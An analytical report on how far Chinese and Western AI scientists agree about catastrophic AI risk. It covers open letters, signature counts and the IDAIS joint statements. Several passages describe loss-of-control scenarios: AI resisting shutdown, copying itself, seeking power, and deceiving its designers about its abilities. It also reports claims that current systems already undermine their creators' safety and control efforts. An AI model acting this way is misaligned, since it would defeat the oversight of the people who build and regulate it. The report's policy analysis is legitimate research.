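# Do Chinese and Western AI Scientists Agree on Catastrophic Risk?

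## What agreement between Chinese and Western AI scientists would mean

Since 2023, some of China's best-known AI scientists have joined Western colleagues in warning that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. China and the United States build the world's most capable AI systems and treat each other as rivals. People who hope the two countries will cooperate often cite the joint warnings as proof that the scientists, at least, agree.

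The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known warning, declared in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), more than 370 experts and executives signed, three of them Chinese: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Less than a year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two leading universities, what was most likely to cause human extinction. AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

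American adults had also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them nearly the same question, so the gap is probably not unique to China. The students' answers also don't strictly contradict the signers' position. Students are not AI researchers, and whether the two groups disagree depends on the question, since someone who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want governments to take it seriously.

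### The people who sign

A few names recur on the joint warnings. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and spent thirty years at American universities before returning to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua. Matt Sheehan (2024) calls him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, studies technology policy rather than computer science and has chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.

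On the Western side, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

These scientists know one another and write together. Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Bengio and Zhang signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Because the same names recur, the number of warnings is a poor guide to how many scientists agree. Five warnings signed by Yao, for example, are repeated evidence of Yao's views and add little about anyone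 else's.

### The dangers in question

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (Gittings, 2024) notes that most definitions of existential risk include more than extinction. It also borrows the principle, from a 2015 climate report to which Tsinghua contributed, that a very low probability can still be a very high risk if the impact is catastrophic. A scientist who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone may therefore still count it among the gravest risks. Gittings leaves AI out of his study and does not regard it as a threat on the level of nuclear war, climate change or pandemics, except where its misapplication might set off a nuclear war.

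AI could cause catastrophic harm in two main ways. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues list both. They require different defences, since keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists does not prevent a system from resisting its operators.

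Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and most loss-of-control arguments concern systems beyond today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would surpass them at all or nearly all. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each improvement helps produce the next. A very fast version is called an intelligence explosion.

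None of these terms has a settled meaning. A group of US senators acknowledged in 2024 that there was no widespread agreement on what AGI means. Some Chinese surveys use the term "strong AI", which covers both AGI and superintelligence. The distinction can matter a good deal, because the AI safety blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. He also notes that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), the Chinese term for an intelligence explosion, to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

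### One word for safety and security

A larger translation problem is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". For years senior Communist Party leaders have said that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. In English, "secure, reliable and controllable" suggests technology that the state commands and foreigners cannot cut off or subvert, while "safe, reliable and controllable" suggests a machine that does what its operators intend and does not hurt them. Sheehan judged from context that the leaders mostly meant national security and sovereign control. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, read the phrase in the second sense in a commentary on a revised national framework for AI. As China Daily reported it, Hong took the phrase to mean that AI must not become a runaway threat to human survival. Both readings may be correct,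 because the phrase may have meant different things at different times and to different speakers.

Official translators have not settled on "safety" or "security" for *anquan* either. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, uses *anquan* three times in one sentence of the Chinese text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The matching sentence in the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* uses "security" twice and "safety" once. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced v1.0 under the headline *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Where the context leaves the meaning open, Sheehan writes "safety/security", as does the translation newsletter ChinAI in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

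*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) warns against "imagined convergence", in which Western analysts see Chinese companies pledge *anquan* and think of rogue AI, while Chinese standards on *anquan* put the regime's political security first. The warning is fair, but it does not show that the word excludes catastrophic risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes one TC260 document that tells companies both to be careful with models able to deceive humans or copy themselves and to guard against content that incites subversion of state power. Joint scientific statements are less ambiguous because they usually name the danger explicitly, with words such as "extinction".

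### Five things to agree about

Even a clear sentence can cover very different beliefs. Two people may agree or disagree about whether a risk exists, how likely it is, when it could arrive, by what mechanism, and what to do about it. Here are two invented scientists, both of whom could sign the 2023 extinction statement in good conscience:

| | Signer A | Signer B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the risk exist? | Yes | Yes |
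| How likely is it? | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| When could it arrive? | Late this century | Within ten years |
| By what mechanism? | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | A superintelligence pursues its own goals and resists shutdown |
| What should be done? | Control access to dangerous biological tools | Stop building more capable systems, by treaty |

Signer A is sincere. The US congressman Don Beyer has argued similarly that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity is too much to ignore. The organisers deliberately kept their statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text would help. More people will sign a statement that leaves out probability, date and mechanism, but we learn less from each signature about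 what the signer believes.

Two real signers, Bengio and Zeng, differ in these ways too. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could come "in as little as a few years" if people gave a powerful AI a badly specified goal that implied preserving itself. Zeng starts from how humans behave. He has written that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and that people who are unkind to other forms of life can hardly expect kindness from it. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety non-profit MIRI, Zeng told the UN Security Council that there is a risk of extinction in both the short and the long term, and that it may take decades to give a superintelligence practical reasons to protect humankind. Neither man was answering the other, and each may accept the other's account, but the two accounts would give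 an engineer different problems to fix.

The sharper contrast on timing is within China, where Yao looks closer to Bengio than to Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. Sheehan reports that at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao wanted research to shift urgently towards safety.

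Some working researchers also disagree with the famous names about the mechanism of catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in a large survey of the field. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey dwelt on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

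People who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree about how to reduce it. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most advanced models and tightening controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found a milder response in China's wider technology and policy community, where many doubted Amodei's motives or the plan's feasibility. A few influential policy people told them that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing down. The disagreement also exists within the United States, where Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", as Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

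### Three groups on each side

"Scientists" is too broad a word here, so this report distinguishes elite scientists, working scientists and officials. Elite scientists are the senior figures who sign international statements, advise governments or run major laboratories. Working scientists are the much larger group of researchers and engineers who build and study AI systems. Some people belong to more than one group. Xue has chaired a ministry's expert committee, and Yao, Zeng and Xue all help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to national AI safety institutes.

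Agreement among the elite is weak evidence of what working scientists think, because people choose whether to sign statements. Those who think the danger is nonsense don't sign, and nobody publishes a list of who declined. Collections of quotations are also selective. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their work can show that such concern exists in both countries but not how common it is. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as "some influential minority".

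Officials also have other reasons to speak or keep silent. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 intergovernmental statement on frontier AI risk, but Sheehan notes that Beijing also feared being excluded from international rule-making and would have wanted to take part in any case. Chinese policy advisers often repeat the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An American official may likewise have heard Hinton's warnings and still put the race with China first.

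The link between scientists and officials also differs between the two countries. Sheehan argues that academics fill China's government advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, whereas company executives dominate the debate in the United States. For this reason, Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats the commentary of leading Chinese thinkers as a clue to where policy might go. It is probably no more than a clue. A fair comparison between the countries therefore matches people in similar roles. Comparing Bengio with a Chinese ministry, or Yao with the average engineer in California, mixes a difference between countries with a difference between occupations.

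### Agreement and convergence

Two groups agree if their views are similar at a given moment, and converge if their views grow more alike over time. Much writing on the subject confuses the two. Showing convergence requires measuring both groups in the same way at least twice. Suppose the share of researchers who worry about extinction rose from 20 to 40 per cent in China and from 40 to 60 per cent in the West. Worry would have increased in both groups, but they would not have converged, because the gap between them would still be 20 percentage points.

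Sheehan documents a real shift among Chinese scientists. Before about 2020, it was unclear whether they shared Western worries about catastrophic risk. Yao then began to raise the issue in talks, more often and more urgently in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. But Western alarm grew in the same months. Earlier silence is also hard to interpret, since scientists who had not yet spoken may have been unconcerned or may not have been asked.

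### What cooperation needs

The question matters in practice because rivals sometimes help each other with safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Sheehan argued in 2024 that similar sharing might one day be possible in narrow technical areas of AI, and that it would first require "mutual recognition of a common threat".

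That requires less than agreement on all five points. Engineers who compare tests for whether a model can help design a pathogen need to agree about the mechanism, but not about dates or treaties. A joint slowdown would require much more, including some shared view of how soon the danger might arrive. The two governments have so far taken only easier steps. Lee reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

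In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan aims for confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, and does not require trust. He writes that American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a danger "very seriously", but that they can often tell over the course of a dialogue who has thought hard about it.

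## Open letters and papers signed by Chinese scientists

The usual evidence that Chinese and Western scientists agree is that their names appear on the same documents. Between March 2023 and October 2025, scientists in China signed four international appeals about advanced AI and co-wrote one paper with Western colleagues. The five texts range from a single sentence about priorities to a call for a prohibition, so the signatures don't all mean the same thing.

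### The texts of 2023

The earliest appeal came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Other AI research could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

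The letter collected 31,810 signatures. MIRI lists Zeng Yi among the signers, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reportedly signed too. The total includes Elon Musk and members of the public as well as scientists, so it can't be used to work out what share of the scientists who signed were Chinese.

Some less famous signers explained themselves to Hong Kong's South China Morning Post in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One named Cai, apparently the computer scientist Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, said that AI was advancing so fast that "we only have a couple of years". He thought it foolish to pray that a smarter AI would still feel compassion for humans. Another, named Zhang, wanted big companies to coordinate better and expected many people to lose their jobs, but did not agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan, an associate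 dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about students. His university planned to ask them not to use the technology for a semester.

Only Cai's answer is plainly about catastrophic risk. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. This range was broad enough to accommodate all three men's views, and even someone worried about homework could sign in good faith.

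The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 named one danger and did not commit its signers to any law, pause or treaty. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They also advertised "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signers, so they evidently valued having Chinese names.

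A few more Chinese experts signed after the three at the launch. Of the first 690 or so names on the Center for AI Safety's published list, about 310 have the label "AI Scientists". Four of these work at institutions in mainland China: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Two more work for Chinese companies, Hongwei Qin at SenseTime and Hongyi Zhang at ByteDance, though either might live abroad. The six make up about 2 per cent of the AI scientists. The organisers applied the label loosely, giving it to a director of marketing science at Meta but listing Hengjin Cai, a professor of computer science, under "Other Notable Figures".

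*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is a much stronger statement to sign. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors first posted it in October 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.

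Four of the paper's 25 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. That is 16 per cent, eight times the Chinese share of the AI scientists who signed the extinction statement. The higher share doesn't show that Chinese concern rose, because a few people chose the authors and clearly wanted China represented. The paper is better evidence of these four people's views than a signature on the one-sentence statement would be, because authors are answerable for a whole argument.

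### Red lines, a prohibition and a letter to Washington

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched a global call for AI red lines. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, and the campaigners also use the term for things people should not do with AI. Signers asked governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement.

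Signers accepted a deadline for an agreement on red lines without having to agree on what those lines should be. The organisers gave examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but endorsed none of them and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The IDAIS scientists had already proposed specific lines.

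More than 300 prominent people signed. The campaign's website displays about 65 of them, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue. Roughly twenty of those displayed are AI researchers, of whom three (about 15 per cent) work in China. Here too the organisers chose whom to display, so that share partly reflects their selection.

The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation, as did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign as organisations, although OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals.

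A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed. The institute's newsletter named Andrew Yao among the scientists who signed and Peng Zhang, probably the chief executive of Z.ai, among the company executives. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory. As with the pause letter, the signatories are largely members of the public, and the total doesn't show what share of the scientists are Chinese.

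Signers disagree about how much a prohibition commits them to. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the launch announcement, quotes Stuart Russell as saying that the prohibition is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds a technology that could cause extinction. Others presumably signed because they wanted a ban.

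The large letter of 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July. It warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond human understanding or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day.

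Chinese laboratories are almost absent from the petition's list of signers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list when it had 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That leaves 18 people from all other companies, and at least one of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, works for another American firm. The absence probably means very little, because even an engineer at a Beijing laboratory who shared every worry in the text would find it odd to petition the US government.

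### Whether names thin out as demands harden

If Chinese scientists were willing to acknowledge a danger but not to accept limits on AI, their signatures should disappear from letters and papers that make stricter demands.

| Text | What signers ask for | Signers in China | Share of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months | Zeng and several lesser-known experts | Unknown |
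| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority | Six AI scientists, two of them at Chinese firms | About 2% of listed AI scientists |
| *Managing extreme AI risks*, October 2023 | Safety budgets, licences, power to halt | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Gao | 16% of authors |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue | About 15% of AI researchers on display |
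| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Unknown |

The famous signers also backed the tougher texts. Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed the extinction statement, the paper, the red lines and the prohibition. Yao was not one of the three Chinese experts who signed the extinction statement, the mildest of the five texts, at its launch, but he later signed much tougher ones. It is unclear whether lesser-known signers such as Zhan Xianyuan and Hongwei Qin would support a prohibition.

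The leading Western academics Bengio, Hinton and Russell also signed the prohibition. The Western names missing from it are those of company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement, but none is among the signers the Future of Life Institute announced for the prohibition, though researchers from their companies did sign it.

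Some Westerners who don't run companies also signed only the milder statement. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blogger who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone recalls declining to sign the "deeply flawed" pause letter and then happily signing the extinction statement. So someone who doesn't sign a tough demand can still be very worried about the risk.

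As far as the evidence goes, the drop in signatures has more to do with people's jobs than their nationality. Peng Zhang's example might even suggest that Chinese executives are bolder than American ones, but he is only one person, and his company was behind the leading American companies, which a rule against superintelligence would have stopped first.

The pause letter's demand was also tougher on some signers' countries than on others'. In March 2023 no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4, so a six-month pause on anything more powerful would have held back American laboratories and given Chinese ones time to catch up. A Chinese signature is therefore not necessarily a sign of greater alarm. This is no reason to doubt Zeng's sincerity, since he had worried about AI for years.

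### What a signature count can show

A letter can get ten times as many signatures in one country as in another even when the same share of researchers agree with it. For example, if two countries each have 10,000 AI researchers and 40 per cent agree with the letter, it has 4,000 supporters in each country. If 5 per cent of those supporters sign in the first country and 0.5 per cent sign in the second, the letter gets 200 signatures in the first and 20 in the second.

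The trouble gets worse when one reasons backwards from the count, as readers of real letters must. The number of signatures is a product:

signatures = researchers × share who agree × share of those who sign

The number of signatures on a letter does not show what share of researchers agree with it. If 20 out of 10,000 researchers sign, it could be that 40 per cent agree and 0.5 per cent of those sign, or that 4 per cent agree and 5 per cent of those sign. The count shows only that at least 20 people were willing to put their names to the text. Even that slightly overstates agreement, because some signers, like the Zhang who signed the pause letter, rejected parts of what they signed.

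About 2 per cent of the 310 AI scientists who signed the extinction statement worked in China. If a quarter of the world's AI researchers work there, a figure assumed only for illustration, researchers elsewhere signed at about seventeen times the Chinese rate. This gap may not reflect a large difference of opinion, because the number of signatories also varied widely between two American-owned companies that each employed many AI researchers. About 60 of the 310 worked at Google DeepMind and two worked at Meta. DeepMind's chief executive had signed, while the Center for AI Safety noted that no leader at Meta had.

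Meta's researchers may have been less worried, which surely explains some of the gap. But because a thirtyfold gap can appear between two employers with no national border involved, a seventeenfold gap between countries is weak evidence that their scientists hold different views. Three years later, 62 people at Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Their views may have changed, the company may have hired different people, or signing may have become easier.

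Invitations, like employers, influence the signing rate. People tend to hear about a statement from colleagues, and this seems to have produced clusters on the extinction list. Ten of its AI scientists were at the University of Toronto, Hinton's university, compared with four at institutions in all of mainland China. A scientist may be missing from the list because nobody asked them to sign, whatever their view of extinction risk.

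The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese. Most Chinese AI researchers read English papers for their work, so few can have had trouble understanding the letter. But the lack of a Chinese version may well have affected how widely it circulated in China and whether researchers there thought it was meant for them.

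Political risk may be the largest influence on whether Chinese scientists sign, and it is the hardest to measure. The organisers of these appeals are mostly American or European, and their lists include people whom a professor at a Chinese state institution might prefer not to sign alongside. The campaigners for red lines introduce Audrey Tang as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. A Turing Award winner can probably sign alongside such people at less risk than a young lecturer can.

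American employees are also cautious about signing publicly. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 (almost a quarter) signed anonymously, even though they were supporting a fairly mild request to their own government. A list that required names would have left out all 267.

Signing may also have become less risky over the years. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judge that senior Chinese figures, by signing the extinction statement and attending the Bletchley summit later that year, helped to legitimise AI safety as a possible policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth. If they are right, the early signers made it safer for others to follow, and more Chinese names on later letters could mean that people who were already worried felt freer to say so.

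### How much weight a signature deserves

Signing a public warning is stronger evidence of concern than answering an anonymous survey, which takes a minute and has no consequences. Yao and Zeng have repeatedly signed increasingly strong warnings that colleagues, ministries and foreign journalists can hold against them for years. Yao and Xue also helped write a detailed paper. All this is hard to explain as politeness to foreign hosts, and it is evidence against the claim that no serious Chinese scientist worries about losing control of AI.

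Signing can also bring invitations abroad and a seat at international meetings. But a scientist who wanted those could have signed only the extinction statement, which contained no demands, without calling for a prohibition.

These letters and papers don't show what the scientists who did not sign them think, and most of what people outside China have noticed comes from the same four or five Chinese signatories. Some researchers in China evidently saw this problem early, since within a month of the pause letter they were polling people about the letter for *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

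The other weakness is vague wording, though signers have argued about whether it is a weakness. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, objected that any workable version of the policy in the Statement on Superintelligence "would not feel nice to sign". He thought stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global body with dangerous powers, which the statement doesn't mention. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

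Tegmark's reply is a good defence of the statement as campaigning, which aims to show that many people object to something and leaves the details for later. It is less useful for finding out whether Yao and Bengio want the same thing. Both could sign and then discover in negotiations that one had in mind a licence and the other a treaty with inspectors.

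## The joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unlike most people who sign open letters, the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety help write the statements they sign. They spend two or three days drafting each one together, so anyone who dislikes a sentence can try to get it changed. Each of the five meetings so far has produced a statement, the first near Oxford in October 2023 and the latest in London in April 2026. The statements describe both the danger and the remedies at some length, so they are probably the best evidence of how much senior Chinese and Western scientists can agree on in writing.

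### How a meeting works

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series and convened its first meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, about two weeks before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the purpose included preventing "worst-case outcomes", including human extinction. People who did not take extinction seriously presumably did not attend.

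FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised the Oxford meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The Safe AI Forum has run the series since. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded the Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

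Local partners co-host each meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that the Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the March 2024 meeting. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted in Venice that September, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted in July 2025. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. Leaders of some host institutions have also signed the statements. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

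The scientists usually write their statement before they meet powerful people. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation, finished the statement, and took it the next day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. By the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice they presented their text to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed it. In Shanghai they again met senior officials and technology executives. That meeting was well timed, ending the day before the opening of the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks.

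Attendees do not have to sign the statements. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Oxford meeting, but only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded. The published list has 19 names. The organisers described Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as a prominent attendee of the Shanghai meeting. His laboratory co-hosted that meeting and two of its researchers signed, but he is not on the list of signatories. He may have objected to something, or he may have thought that the head of a state-backed laboratory should not sign.

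### From Oxford to Shanghai

The Oxford signers first warned of misuse, writing that developers' safety filters were easy to get round and that frontier systems might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also described a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether. Because of these dangers, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The text, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives in English and Chinese, cites no studies.

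The signers' demands were heavy for 2023. They wanted governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to submit to independent audits. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, but the signers did not define the red lines. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Yao, Zhang and others, gave the same figure that month. The two texts together provide little more evidence of agreement than either would alone.

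Five months later the Beijing signers supplied the missing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
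- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

The rule on weapons is about misuse, and most of the others are about loss of control. The other rules rely on the one on deception, since testing a system for dangerous abilities is pointless if it can hide them from its testers. The signers put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not break the rules. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if their domestic rules fell short of an international standard.

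Some of the wording is open to interpretation. A company that uses AI to build better AI could say that it had not crossed a line because its managers had explicitly approved and assisted the work. The word "unduly" doesn't specify how much power is too much. Such phrases may have been necessary to get 24 people to sign, but two signers could agree on the list and still disagree about whether a particular laboratory had violated it.

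The Beijing statement says the risks from AI could be "catastrophic or even existential" and could arrive "within our lifetimes". It contains no experimental results and argues mainly from the precedent of the Cold War, when scientists and governments coordinated to avert thermonuclear catastrophe.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, pointed out in *AI Safety in China #13* that nothing in the statement was binding and that two of the company signers, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Li Hang of ByteDance, had not previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. Later the same month Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, told an audience that at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research spending should go to safety, although the statement he had just signed called for a third.

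Zhang Hongjiang justified his figure by the possibility that AI could drive humanity extinct, and compared AI unfavourably with nuclear power equipment, where he said safety takes 95 per cent of research spending. Zhang Ya-Qin's call for safety funding was also below a third. Both men were sincerely worried, but both had signed for at least twice what they asked for when speaking alone. A jointly drafted number is one that all the signatories can accept, and it may differ noticeably from what each would have written alone.

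In Venice the scientists turned to institutions. They put loss of control ahead of malicious use, at least in English, and argued that because the risks are global, AI safety is a "global public good". States should treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. The evidence was again thin, mostly a claim about when experts expect AI to match human intelligence. The proposals were detailed:

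- An international body would bring national safety authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports and "tripwires", levels of capability that trigger action.
- Developers of models above a set threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.
- New funds would pay for research into verification, meaning ways for states to check developers' claims and perhaps one another's. The methods might eventually include mechanisms built into AI chips.

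In the longer term, the Venice signers wanted an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". That is close to the conditional prohibition of superintelligence that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a year later. The Venice statement did not include the earlier demand for a third of research budgets. Instead, the new funds were to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, a phrase open to interpretation.

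The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was the first to base its argument on the behaviour of existing systems. Its signers wrote that some of today's AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples and case studies of deception. Loss of control was now clearly the main concern. In *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) summarised the argument that because systems already deceive their developers, systems more intelligent than humans might escape human control or fall into criminal hands. Gu contrasted this with the Beijing statement, which he read as more about preventing abuse.

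The Shanghai signers asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and systems that are safe by design.

The word "propensity" means the signers are claiming that systems tend to behave this way, as well as being able to. A scientist could sign the 2023 extinction statement on the basis of a thought experiment, but the Shanghai signers made a claim about current systems that other researchers can test.

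### London's turn to misuse

The scientists who met at the Royal Society in London nine months later, on 17–19 April 2026, wrote almost entirely about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about non-state actors, "from terrorist groups to lone individuals". Loss of control had moved to the last paragraph, among "the broader set of risks ahead". The word "existential", which the Oxford and Beijing signers both used, does not appear.

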